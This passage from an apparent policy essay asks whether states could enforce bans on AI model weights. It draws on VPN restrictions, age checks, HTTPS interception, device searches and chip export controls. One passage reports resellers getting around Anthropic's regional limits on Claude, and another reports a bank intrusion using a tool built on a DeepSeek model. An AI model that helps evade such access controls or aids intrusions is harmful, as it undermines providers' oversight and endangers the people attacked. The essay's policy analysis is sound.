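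The package has delivered a terabyte of data every week, enough for ten 100-gigabyte model files, to a country where few homes had an internet connection. Cubans built the system mainly because internet access was scarce and expensive, and the government largely tolerated it. The compilers kept politics and pornography out to avoid trouble. Cuba's experience therefore shows how much data people can move by hand at low cost, but not what would happen if the police tried hard to stop them.

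### USB drives in North Korea

North Korea tries hard to keep out foreign media, but smugglers have long brought in South Korean films and dramas from China, first on discs and later on USB drives and memory cards. A December 2020 law punishes watching South Korean material with years of forced labour and allows the death penalty for distributing large amounts. The UN human rights office reported in September 2025, after more than 300 interviews with people who had left the country, that the authorities had executed people for distributing foreign dramas.

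The best-known figures on viewing come from South Korea's unification ministry, which surveyed 6,351 people who had fled the North. More than 80% of those who left between 2016 and 2020 said they had watched foreign videos there. That share almost certainly overstates how common viewing was nationwide, because most people who escape come from provinces along the Chinese border, where smuggled goods are easiest to find, and foreign films may be part of why some of them left.

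The figure also describes the years before the harshest law. North Korea sealed its border in early 2020 because of the pandemic, and very few people have escaped since, so nobody outside knows how much viewing continues. The survey shows that foreign media reached many people despite severe penalties and almost no internet access. It doesn't show that extreme punishment fails, because it can't measure whether executions later reduced the audience.

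Weights are harder to use than films, which play on a cheap portable device, but they are not always harder to carry. A model with 8 billion numbers, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary USB drive. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion numbers accounted for about three quarters of downloads. The largest models are hundreds of times bigger and need a hard drive, which a traveller can still easily carry. However, North Koreans lack the hardware to run them.

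### What filters can keep out

Filters work best on software that depends on something its user does not control. A chatbot runs on its owner's servers and usually requires an account, so the state can block the connection and the owner can refuse the customer. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that resellers get around these controls by supplying people in China with access to Claude models, which Anthropic does not offer there. But a reseller's customers still need a working connection every day, and they lose the service when the reseller's accounts close.

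VPN apps need updates because the filters they evade keep changing. Commercial games depend on payment, so a government can license the company that sells them and require stores to check the licence. Blocking either kind of software therefore takes away much of its value, even after people have it.

Downloaded weights keep working without an account, updates or payments, but they lose value as newer models overtake them. If a government kept out all new releases, the models people already had would fall further behind each month, even if the government never found any of them. None of the countries described here has tried this, and China's mirrors and platforms supply new models as they appear.

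## Do democracies that restrict websites go on to restrict VPNs?

A democracy needs a majority for each new measure, whereas the governments of China, Russia and Iran can tighten their filters without winning a free vote. The law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) explained in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* how a majority can form for strict enforcement that most voters did not want at first.

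### How a weak ban can produce a strict one

Volokh's example is marijuana, with three possible policies: no ban, a weak ban that the police enforce lightly, and a strict ban with intrusive searches and heavy penalties. Some people who oppose any ban would still prefer a weak one to a strict one. Other opponents think that an ignored law leads people to despise the law in general, so they would vote against any ban but, once a weak one exists, would prefer a strict one.

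In *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes*, a later serialisation of the article, Volokh (2022) illustrates the effect with a hypothetical electorate in which any policy change needs 55% of the vote.

| First choice | Second choice | Last choice | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | Weak ban | Strict ban | 10% |
| No ban | Strict ban | Weak ban | 20% |
| Weak ban | No ban | Strict ban | 20% |
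| Weak ban | Strict ban | No ban | 10% |
| Strict ban | No ban | Weak ban | 10% |
| Strict ban | Weak ban | No ban | 30% |

A proposal to go straight from no ban to a strict ban gets only 50% of the vote and fails. A weak ban gets 60% and passes, and a strict ban then gets 60% against the weak one. Repealing the strict ban would get only 50%, so it stays, even though no voter has changed their mind.

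The last step depends on two groups that move in opposite directions. Once a weak ban exists, the 20% who prefer no ban but like an ignored ban least join the strict side. The 10% who like a weak ban best, but would have chosen a strict ban over none, leave the strict side. Strict enforcement gains support only if the first group is larger. A small gain can be enough, as in another of Volokh's examples, where 54% of voters already want a strict ban and the swing group is 2%.

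Volokh also lists reasons opinions may harden. People resent lawbreakers who get away with it. A ban drives out the most law-abiding users and sellers, so those who remain attract less sympathy. Politicians look weak if they give up on a law that people flout. Former US president William Howard Taft opposed Prohibition because he thought it would be hard to enforce, but later, as chief justice, he upheld warrantless wiretaps used to enforce it.

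Laws that require websites to check ages are a good test of the theory. Such a law is a weak ban if it doesn't restrict VPNs, because a user can use one to appear to be in a country without the law. Limiting VPNs would make the ban stricter.

### Britain's age checks and the rise in VPN use

Child-safety duties under the UK's Online Safety Act took effect on 25 July 2025. Services that allow pornography or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders must use "highly effective" age checks, such as facial age estimation or photo ID, to keep children away from it. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, counted more than 69 million checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025 (*Report on the use of age assurance*, 2026). Estimated daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third, although some of the missing visitors were probably using VPNs.

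Estimates of the rise in VPN use vary with the data source. Ofcom first reported that daily users of VPN apps had doubled to about 1.5 million and then fallen to 900,000 by November, which suggested a brief surge. After changing data suppliers, it reported a lasting rise of 83%, from 1.2 million daily users before the checks began to 2.2 million. Both sets of figures cover only VPN apps. Internet Society's *Briefing Online Safety Act* (2025) gives an increase of "up to 1,400%", which can't describe the country as a whole if Ofcom's 83% is even roughly right.

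Politicians worried mainly about children, but Ofcom found no evidence that children trying to avoid age checks caused the increase. In May 2026, BMG Research surveyed 2,299 people aged 11 to 17 for the technology department. *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) reports that 26% had ever used a VPN and 7% had used one to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games, while 39% had got around an age check of some kind, mostly simple ones that ask for a tick or a date of birth. Children may hide such behaviour from a survey, especially one that reaches them through their parents. Even so, a VPN ban would not stop the most common method, lying about one's age.

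### What Parliament did

In September 2025 the British government said it was monitoring VPN use and that services promoting VPNs as a way around the checks could face enforcement action, according to Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2025), a copy of the Lords record. A month later, LBC reported that a technology minister, Baroness Lloyd, had said there were "no current plans" to ban VPNs but had not ruled anything out. By December, members of the Lords were asking her to make services look for signs that a VPN user might be a British child.

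In January 2026 the Lords voted 207 to 159 to ban providing VPNs to anyone under 18, according to TechRadar's *UK government targets VPNs in new online safety consultation*. The Conservative peer Lord Nash, who proposed the ban, accused the government of using a consultation to delay. The ban, as written in UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill*, covered only VPNs that businesses provide to consumers. It would not have applied to company networks or, apparently, to free services run by volunteers, such as Tor.

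The Commons rejected the ban on 9 March, but the government replaced it with a broad power to restrict children's access to "internet services" through later regulations, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act* (2026). That wording is broad enough to include VPNs, and press reports at the time said the minister could use the power to limit children's use of them. The bill became law on 29 April.

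The government then decided not to use the power against VPNs. In its July response to the consultation, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the technology department (DSIT) wrote, "We will not ban or age-gate VPNs." It cited the risks to privacy, the effect on business and the danger that children would move to worse VPN services. It also asked Ofcom to study how websites can detect VPN traffic and stop children from using VPNs to get past safeguards, and said it would take further action if evasion became a significant problem.

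Britain has therefore followed part of Volokh's sequence. A weak rule led to evasion, and one house of Parliament treated the evasion as a reason for a stricter rule. But there is little sign of his swing group. The campaign for VPN limits came from people who already wanted strong child protection, and no published poll has tracked opponents of age checks to see whether they now want stricter enforcement.

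The pressure to restrict VPNs may return in spring 2027, when the government intends to bar social media companies from serving under-16s. The ban will give many more children a reason to look for a way around the rules. TechRadar's *Three years after the Online Safety Act*, from November 2026, reports that VPN providers expect renewed attention when it begins. Ministers already have the power to respond without another act of Parliament.

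### State bills in the United States

Many American states require age checks on pornography sites, and the Supreme Court upheld Texas's version in June 2025. David Lang and colleagues compared internet searches in states that adopted such laws with an estimate of what they would have been without the laws. Searches for VPNs rose by about 24%, and searches for a large site that ignored the laws rose by about 48%. Search data can't show how many of the searchers were children or whether they went on to use a VPN.

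Wisconsin's Assembly Bill 105 would have required adult sites to check visitors' ages and block anyone using a known VPN's IP address. A site can't reliably tell where a VPN user is, so it would have had to block VPN users everywhere or risk breaking Wisconsin's law. The state Assembly passed the bill with the VPN clause in March 2025, but legislators removed the clause in February 2026 after digital-rights groups objected.

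Michigan's House Bill 4938, from September 2025, went much further. It would have banned online pornography for adults as well as children, prohibited the sale of circumvention tools, and required internet providers to monitor for and block those tools, which would amount to national-style filtering in a single state. The bill had few sponsors and did not get past committee that year.

Utah did pass a law, Senate Bill 73, which the governor signed in March 2026. It treats anyone physically in Utah as a Utah visitor, whether or not they use a VPN, so a site can't excuse itself by pointing to a foreign IP address. It also forbids covered sites from explaining how to use a VPN to avoid the age checks, much as Russia banned such advice from internet providers' notices in 2018. Utah residents can still legally use VPNs. But a cautious site might block every VPN user or check the age of every visitor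 worldwide, and then the law would have much the same effect as the clause Wisconsin dropped.

### Proposals and orders in other democracies

In late 2025 Denmark's culture ministry drafted an anti-piracy bill that would have made it illegal to use a VPN to watch foreign streaming content unavailable in Denmark or to reach blocked sites. Critics called it a VPN ban, and the culture minister, Jakob Engel-Schmidt, withdrew the VPN provision within weeks, saying he had never intended to outlaw VPNs.

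French ministers have talked about restricting VPNs but have not proposed a law. After the National Assembly voted in January 2026 to keep under-15s off social media, the digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said VPNs were next on her list. Courts have gone further to fight piracy. In May 2025 a Paris court ordered several large VPN companies, including NordVPN and Proton, to block about 200 sites that streamed sports illegally.

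Australia has barred under-16s from major social networks since December 2025 and makes the platforms responsible for enforcing the ban. According to a peer quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Children* (2025), the Australian regulator has services check VPN traffic for technical and behavioural signs that the user is a child in Australia. A social network can often guess a user's country without the IP address, from the user's contacts, language and posting hours. This approach works only for services with accounts, and it requires them to study their users more closely.

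Brazil escalated fastest, in a single court decision. On 30 August 2024, Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes blocked X nationwide because the company had defied court orders, including one to appoint a legal representative. He also set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for anyone who used a VPN to reach the site. He ordered Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores, but suspended that part within hours. X complied and returned in October. In the Indian territory of Jammu and Kashmir, officials have repeatedly and temporarily banned VPNs in particular districts, citing security.

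### Long-standing blocks without VPN bans

Most democracies that block websites have left VPNs alone. A Danish court ordered an internet provider to block the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay in 2008, and the English High Court ordered BT to block the piracy site Newzbin2 in 2011. Australia has had a law for blocking pirate sites since 2015. Many European countries also block gambling sites or child abuse material. Throughout, people could use VPNs to get around these blocks. Britain's first serious attempt to restrict VPNs came 14 years after the Newzbin2 order and was prompted by age checks.

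One reason is that a film studio benefits from every customer a block discourages, so it can tolerate some evasion. Another is that blocks on pirate sites inconvenience relatively few people, while age checks affect every adult who uses a popular service. Russia also came under much more pressure from evasion once it blocked services that millions of people used. A ban on AI model weights would affect far fewer people than age checks do, which should reduce the pressure. But its supporters could tolerate much less evasion, because one copy that gets through can supply everyone else.

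The French piracy order is a partial exception to this record. It leaves VPNs legal but makes their providers apply a blocklist, which Russia's 2017 law also required. However, the French order covered named sites and followed a court case in which the VPN companies could contest it. Italy and Spain have also started to include VPN companies in anti-piracy measures. If democracies move gradually towards controlling VPNs, requiring providers to block sites seems a more likely route than a ban.

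### What slows the step

Companies need VPNs, so even the British peers who wanted a ban exempted business use. But a government can restrict consumer VPNs and leave corporate ones alone, so consumer VPN companies have to defend themselves. Kape Technologies, which owns several VPN brands, told the British government that universal age checks would be expensive and would create security risks. Kape has an obvious interest, but the children's charity NSPCC also opposed a ban.

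Technical advice has had some influence too. FIPR (2026), a British research foundation, told the government that age-gating VPNs is "an essentially pointless and harmful exercise" because Tor is free, fairly easy to use and works against any check that applies only in one country. It also warned that persistent teenagers would turn to riskier methods, such as borrowing the phone of someone who could then blackmail them. "Pointless" is too strong for curious 12-year-olds, since a little extra trouble may well stop them, but it fairly describes a measure meant for determined users, whom FIPR thinks almost no system can stop.

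Constitutional rights can stop a democracy that restricts websites from going on to restrict VPNs. Volokh argues that they also make moderate measures easier to accept, because people who fear a strict ban know that the courts would strike it down. In the United States, a law against VPNs would face a First Amendment challenge, but the Supreme Court's Texas decision shows that the right to free speech does not prevent age checks themselves. Courts can also extend restrictions to VPNs, as those in Paris and Brasília did.

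Public opposition worked quickly in Denmark and less well in Britain. Open Rights Group's *Briefing* reports more than 550,000 signatures on a petition against the Online Safety Act, which remains in force, and nine in ten parents who answered the government's consultation wanted the social media ban. Opinion on VPNs was more divided. When asked what the government should do first about evasion, 38% of respondents to the full consultation chose more education for children and 34% chose restricting children's access to VPNs. Respondents chose to take part, so they don't represent the public, but the result gave ministers little reason to act.

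Volokh advises moderates considering a weak ban to ask what enforcement problems it will cause and which stricter measure will then become popular. He suggests they demand assurances against that measure before supporting the ban. Britain's assurance on VPNs came a year after the age checks began, and ministers can withdraw it.

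## What would it take to enforce a weight ban strictly?

A strict weight ban fails once one person brings in a copy and shares it. It therefore needs a far tighter filter than a ban on foreign news, which succeeds if most people give up trying to get around it.

### The chance that one copy gets in

Suppose a filter blocks each attempt to import a banned file with probability *p*. If people make *n* independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is *p*ⁿ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − *p*ⁿ.

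For a filter that blocks 99% of attempts, *p* is 0.99. The chance that at least one copy has got in is about 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 500. A filter that fails a tenth as often reaches the same risk after ten times as many attempts.

| Share of attempts blocked | Chance of a leak after 100 attempts | After 500 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 39% | over 99.9% |
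| 99.99% | 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 99.999% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% |

A government willing to accept a 5% risk of any leak over 10,000 attempts could let through only about one attempt in 195,000. Russia's target for blocking VPNs by 2030 is 92%. If a filter blocked 92% of attempts to import a file, the chance of at least one leak would pass 50% by the ninth attempt.

The formula assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, but real attempts often don't. Two users of the same VPN tend to succeed or fail together, because one update to the filter blocks both. During Iran's January blackout, nearly everyone failed at once, however many people tried. A thousand attempts with one tool may therefore count as only a few independent ones, which favours the censor.

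Differences in skill favour the importers. Suppose 99 people each have a 99.9% chance of failing and one expert has a 50% chance. Using the average failure rate of 99.4%, the formula gives a 45% risk of a leak. The real risk is 55%, nearly all of it due to the expert. People also learn from failure and try different methods.

A banned model spreads only if someone who imports it also shares the file, and some importers won't. A company that obtains the model for its own use has good reason to keep quiet. If one successful importer in ten shares the file, a filter that blocks 99% of attempts leaves a 39% chance that the model spreads after 500 attempts, compared with 99% if every importer shared it. With the same one-in-ten rate, the chance reaches 99% after 5,000 attempts.

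Nobody knows how many attempts there would be to evade a ban, but demand for the strongest models is high. After US officials floated restrictions on Chinese models in the summer of 2026, 179 AI companies signed a letter opposing them, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Most of these companies would obey a ban, but many individuals and foreign-owned firms might not.

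### How big the file is

The model behind that dispute was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, they would occupy 1.4 terabytes and take 31 hours to download at 100 megabits a second.

The published files are slightly larger. A user's copy of the official repository on Hugging Face is 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter, probably because the format stores extra scaling information and keeps parts of the model at higher precision. Downloading it would take about 35 hours. The same connection can download a model with 30 billion parameters, which is about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits each, in 20 minutes.

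A 1.56-terabyte download from abroad stands out on a home connection, and Russia's practice of freezing foreign downloads after a few kilobytes would stop it. A 15-gigabyte file is much harder to identify by volume because it is about the size of a video game. Moonshot split K3's weights into 96 files, most of them about 17 gigabytes, so a filter that checked each connection separately would register even that model as a series of moderate downloads. To notice the whole model, the state would have to add up each customer's traffic over several days.

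A traveller can avoid the network by carrying K3, which is 1.56 terabytes, on a portable drive the size of a wallet. Carrying it on a ten-hour flight moves the data at an average of about 350 megabits a second, faster than many home connections. US Customs and Border Protection searched about 47,000 travellers' devices in the year to September 2024, roughly one for every 9,000 of the more than 420 million people who entered the country. More searches would mean longer queues, since reading 1.56 terabytes at one gigabyte a second takes 26 minutes.

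Importers can choose their route, so a ban is only as strong as its least guarded route. A filter that stops 99.99% of downloads adds little if officers check only one traveller in 9,000.

Once a copy of a model is inside the country, engineers can distribute it by ordinary methods without sending anything across a national border. CNCF describes a tool that downloads a 130-gigabyte model once and lets 200 machines pass the pieces to each other. Separate downloads would have pulled 26 terabytes from the original site. Engineers can also load a model into a network that has no outside connection. Companies do this to save time and money.

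### Ten transfers among ten million

Banned transfers would be rare, so even an accurate detector could raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a country's networks carry 10 million large transfers a day, ten of which contain banned weights. A detector that catches 99% of the banned transfers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would produce about ten correct alarms a day and about 10,000 false ones.

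If an investigator needs half an hour to check each alarm, checking them all takes 5,000 hours a day, which would occupy about 625 people on eight-hour shifts. Automatic blocking would save that labour but interrupt 10,000 lawful backups, updates and video uploads every day. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million.

These inputs are invented, but the effect appears in real traffic too. Wails, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks*, recorded statistics on 54 million ordinary connections over two weeks on a university's wireless network. They mixed in their own connections to Tor, the volunteer relay network, which they ran through tools that disguise Tor traffic. Then they calculated precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

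precision = detection rate ÷ (detection rate + false-alarm rate × ordinary connections per disguised one)

An established detection method caught 98% of the disguised connections and wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, 97% of its alarms were correct. With 1,000 ordinary connections for each disguised one, a ratio that still favors the censor, only 3% were correct. A newer deep-learning method reduced the share of ordinary connections wrongly flagged to about 0.3%, which was still far too many.

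Wails and colleagues then got around this problem by combining evidence from multiple connections to each server, since people who use a proxy keep returning to the same one. With up to 38 connections per server, they identified every Tor server in the test with no false alarms. Storing the necessary records for four billion destinations would take less than 50 gigabytes of memory. A state that wants to ban VPNs can therefore overcome the low base rate, at least against tools that behave consistently and rely on long-lived servers.

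The evidence comes from one campus, and developers can respond with defences against detection. One defence tested in *CenShaper* (Hussain, Ortwein and Ensafi, 2026) cut the detection of disguised proxy traffic from over 85% to about 3%.

Pooling evidence across connections works less well for enforcing a weight ban than a news ban, because people read news every day but need to download a model only once. A small model consists of only a few files, so a server used for one download may never generate enough connections to be detected. For the largest models, total volume is a better signal. If only 10,000 customers a day received more than a terabyte from one foreign address, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms a day.

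### Site blocks and a VPN ban

A strict ban would need several layers of control, because each one leaves a route open that the next has to close. The simplest layer is blocking the sites that host weights. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023 but tolerates domestic mirrors of its files. A state that wanted to keep the files out would have to close the mirrors too, and users would then turn to foreign sites through VPNs.

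Officials in other countries have already argued for going further. Kairat Mamatov, the head of Kyrgyzstan's financial supervision agency, proposed controlling all internet traffic to block foreign casinos, pornography sites and apps. According to Azattyq Asia, a Russian-language service of the broadcaster RFE/RL, his reason was that people were using VPNs to get around the existing bans and gambling away their money and property.

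Russia has gone furthest in enforcing a VPN ban by technical means, and VPN administrators there have reported that some new servers were blocked within minutes. But the government still lets approved organisations use business VPNs, and any of them could use one to download a banned model.

### Reading encrypted traffic

A state that could read encrypted traffic could block a single model without blocking all of Hugging Face.

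A browser accepts a website's identity if a certificate authority, an organisation on a list built into the browser or device, has vouched for the site. If the state gets its own certificate onto the device, its equipment can pose as any website, decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again before sending it on, and the browser gives no warning.

Kazakhstan has tried to intercept HTTPS traffic nationwide. *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020) traces the plan to a November 2015 law that required internet providers to use a "national security certificate" for traffic to and from foreign sites. The government dropped the plan after several organisations sued. It also asked Mozilla, which makes Firefox, to add the certificate to the browser's built-in list of trusted certificates, but Mozilla refused because of incomplete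 audits and the risk of interception.

On 17 July 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan, on the government's instructions, told customers to install a certificate on every phone, tablet and computer. Sundara Raman and colleagues connected to 6,736 servers in the country and checked whether they received the state's certificate instead of the genuine one. They did for 7% of the servers when testing from North America and for 24% when testing from inside Kazakhstan. All the interception took place on the network of Kazakhtelecom, the largest operator.

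The system targeted 37 of the 10,000 popular domains tested, including 20 of Google's and 7 connected with Facebook. Nobody forced people to install the certificate, but most of the targeted sites don't work with a certificate the browser doesn't trust. People who hadn't installed it couldn't use those sites whenever the system intercepted their connection.

The interception ran on and off for 21 days. Kazakhstan's National Security Committee then called it a successful pilot and said it might return, according to the digital-rights group EFF. The government said it aimed to counter security threats from abroad. Sundara Raman and colleagues thought the choice of social media and messaging sites suggested the aim was surveillance.

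Google, Mozilla and Apple responded by making their browsers reject the certificate even if the user had installed it. Engadget reported that in December 2020 providers again told customers they needed a certificate to reach foreign sites. Mozilla (2020) announced that it, Apple, Google and Microsoft would block the new certificate.

Kazakhstan kept intercepting connections. OONI's *Kazakhstan*, a study by a project that measures censorship with the help of volunteers, found that connections to at least 14 domains were intercepted on at least 19 networks between 2021 and 2024. Mainstream browsers show an error when they don't trust a certificate, so for most people the interception now probably blocks the site without letting the state read their traffic. The country also blocked the websites of at least 73 circumvention tools, but OONI found that Tor and Psiphon remained reachable. The security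 service can still shut off the internet temporarily, a power that the Constitutional Court has upheld, according to Azattyq Asia.

Kazakhstan's plan failed because foreign companies make the browsers its people use. Russia has a domestic browser, made by the search company Yandex. After Western sanctions made it harder for Russian sites to renew their certificates in 2022, the state began issuing its own, and Yandex built support for them into its browser. The main browser makers are American, so the United States could try to compel them directly.

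Even if a state could intercept and decrypt internet connections, it could still miss banned weights. If the sender encrypts a file before uploading it, the state sees only random-looking data after decrypting the connection, and lawful backups often look the same.

### Knowing who is connected

Detecting a suspicious transfer is of little use unless the authorities can find the person behind it. China's real-name registration rules usually make that possible. But a registered account identifies the subscriber without showing what the traffic contained, and underground proxy services in China still sell openly enough that researchers could subscribe to dozens of them.

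South Korea tried a narrower version. From 2007 it required large websites to verify commenters' identities to reduce abuse. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users from the company that ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in August 2012, finding no clear reduction in illegal posts and noting that users had moved to foreign sites.

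Identification would also make false alarms more harmful. In the example above, 10,000 people a day would come under suspicion by name for moving large but lawful files.

### Inspecting devices

No network measure can reach a copy that is already on a disk. The most intensive known attempt to search people's devices took place in Xinjiang, a region in western China, during a mass detention campaign against Uyghurs and other Muslims that the government describes as counter-terrorism.

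In July 2017 officials in a district of Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, told residents to install a phone app called Jingwang Weishi, roughly "clean-web guard". Police stopped people to check that they had it. A 2018 analysis for the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports internet freedom, found that the app computed digital fingerprints of files on the phone, compared them with a list and told the user to delete any matches. It also sent the phone's identifying details to a server unencrypted.

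In 2023 Human Rights Watch published an analysis of a leaked police database from the city. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, police had run nearly 11 million searches on 1.2 million phones, looking for any of about 50,000 listed files. They found matches on about 1,400 phones, or roughly one in 850. More than half of the matching files appeared to be common religious material, and fewer than one in ten showed violence.

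Few governments could search a city of about 3.5 million people on this scale. Even there, the database cannot show what people had deleted or hidden at home. Matching exact fingerprints would also miss fine-tuned versions of a banned model.

China's one attempt to put such software on every new computer failed. In May 2009 the industry ministry ordered manufacturers to supply a filter called Green Dam from 1 July, to protect children from pornography. Researchers at the University of Michigan found flaws that let any website the user visited take control of the computer. The ministry postponed the order the day before it was due to take effect, and later said that home users would not have to install the filter.

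North Korea goes further by controlling what a device will open. Florian Grunow and Niklaus Schiess examined a North Korean tablet in 2016 and found that it opened only files that the government had signed or that the user had created on the same device. Such an allowlist would stop a smuggled model however it arrived. A later study by Schiess and the journalist Martyn Williams described escapees who had removed such controls from their phones. For any other country, the larger obstacle is that people already own millions of computers without these controls.

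Wendzel and colleagues add that a state could tamper with hardware before it reaches the customer, or supply its own replacements for popular programs. Both approaches need control over suppliers and would weaken the security of every device affected.

### Checks on computing hardware

Weights do nothing until somebody runs them, so the last layer of enforcement would be processors that block banned models. No country has tried this, and the closest precedent is commercial.

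In February 2021 the chip company Nvidia began selling a graphics card that detected the calculation used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and halved its own speed at that task, to keep the cards available for gamers. A month later Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit, and by May 2022 miners had software that removed it entirely. Nvidia only had to detect one calculation. Permitted and banned language models use the same arithmetic, so a processor enforcing a weight ban would have to identify the weights themselves.

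The alternative is a processor that runs only models an authority has approved. Hugging Face alone hosts more than a million models, and each fine-tuned version would need its own approval. The scheme would also need the cooperation of chip makers in several countries, and processors already in use would remain outside it for years.

Controlling who gets the hardware is more practical. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in the previous year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. But smuggled chips can't be copied, so a control that stops 90% of them leaves the buyers with a tenth of the computing power they wanted. A filter that stops 90% of attempts to import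 a file may achieve almost nothing, because any copy that gets through can be duplicated.

### Very large models need rare machines

The argument that one copy is enough is therefore weakest for the largest models, because someone with a leaked copy would still have to find a machine that can run it. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 chips of the previous generation. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, a page for customers of the computer maker Dell, lists only one compatible server. Such machines cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and most belong to companies that a government can identify and inspect.

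That protection has limits. K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each piece of text it processes, so a user could keep most of the model in cheaper, slower memory. It would then run far too slowly for a business, but perhaps not for one determined person. Someone with a copy could also rent chips in another country.

Hardware controls do almost nothing to enforce a ban on a 30-billion-parameter model, because it can run on a single good gaming graphics card. A government would need to search people's devices. It could enforce a ban on K3 mainly by supervising large computing facilities, which would intrude much less on the public.

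### Copies lose value as models improve

Delay is useful even when a leak is almost certain. If people make 50 attempts a month and the filter blocks 99% of them, the first copy gets through after two months on average. At 99.9%, it takes 20 months, and by then newer models will have overtaken the leaked model. Moonshot reported that its K3 model scored 67.5 on a programming test called DeepSWE, compared with 46.2 for GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese open-weight model. Moonshot chose the comparison and had an interest in showing a large gap, but open-weight models are clearly improving quickly.

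A government that wanted to protect its own AI companies from foreign competition might call a 20-month delay a success. Delay helps less if the aim is safety, because a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon can still do so two years later. The delay also starts over with each new release, while older copies keep circulating.

Defenders can use the time, however. If a model is good at finding software flaws, a delay of several months lets developers use similar models to find and fix those flaws first. Biological defences such as vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment usually take longer to prepare, so the same delay would give less protection against biological threats.

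## Could a weight ban work without national filtering?

A government that bans certain model weights may not need to keep out every copy. It may only want companies to stop using a model, or casual use by students and hobbyists to become rare. Ordinary law can largely achieve either goal without inspecting all of the country's traffic or banning VPNs. Denying a model to everyone is far harder, and a government without a filter would have to act before anybody published the weights.

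### Stopping commercial use

Companies are the easiest users to control, because they have known addresses, auditors and something to lose. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes a supply-chain security programme that may already give the US Commerce Department the legal power to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese AI services. The department used the programme in June 2024 to ban the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, and in January 2025 against Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars.

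The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 would make such a rule easier to enforce. Any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A large American host therefore needs a contract to offer K3 lawfully, and a regulator could forbid that contract.

Smaller users are harder to find. The House Homeland Security Committee warned in November that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that don't disclose its origin. Its report compares this with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to remove from American phone networks, although inspectors could see that equipment. One of the report's 12 recommendations, which Smalley summarises, is an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product.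 The list would depend on suppliers' honesty, but a supplier that lied to a large customer would take a serious legal risk.

A commercial ban does little to stop criminals from using a model. The committee cites public reports that an attacker broke into several South Korean banks in late September and early October with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Forbidding the banks to use DeepSeek would not have protected them.

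### Making casual use rare

Most people who try an open-weight model download it from a well-known site or use a copy hosted by a cloud company. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, points out in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that US law can reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He opposes banning open models as a class but wants to ban those that fail a safety assessment, because mandatory tests would otherwise have no force. He expects a ban to push those models underground, where ordinary companies and users would avoid them.

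Others think a ban is unenforceable once weights are public. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. According to an excerpt on Slashdot, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that banning China's open models is ultimately impossible, although the government could keep them out of its own purchases. MacCarthy replies that opponents of gun control make the same argument, and that governments still ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse material to good effect.

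Peng and Chan are right if the aim is to stop every copy, and MacCarthy is right if the aim is to reduce the number of users. Copyright is the closest of his comparisons, because people can copy a film as easily as a model, yet studios tolerate some evasion. Guns are a poor comparison, because a gun can't be copied and each smuggled one arms one person.

Without a national filter, anyone in the United States can open Alibaba's ModelScope in a browser, and smaller models run on a home computer. MacCarthy therefore goes too far when he writes that bad actors would have to go through a platform like Hugging Face or a large cloud company, though he concedes that the real enforcement problem is facilities and companies outside American jurisdiction. A government could reduce this problem by ordering internet providers to block a few foreign hosting sites, as many democracies do with pirate sites.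 VPN users would still get through, but a government could accept that if it only wanted to make casual use rare.

### What Senator Hawley's bill would have banned

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, U.S. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, which proposed a far broader ban. From 180 days after enactment, it would have banned importing any AI technology or intellectual property "developed or produced in the People's Republic of China". The bill's definition of these covers anything that could contribute to AI capabilities, including hard drives, memory and cloud services made for AI. The bill would also have banned exports of such technology to China, AI research with Chinese institutions, and investment in Chinese AI companies linked to the military, surveillance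 or human rights abuses.

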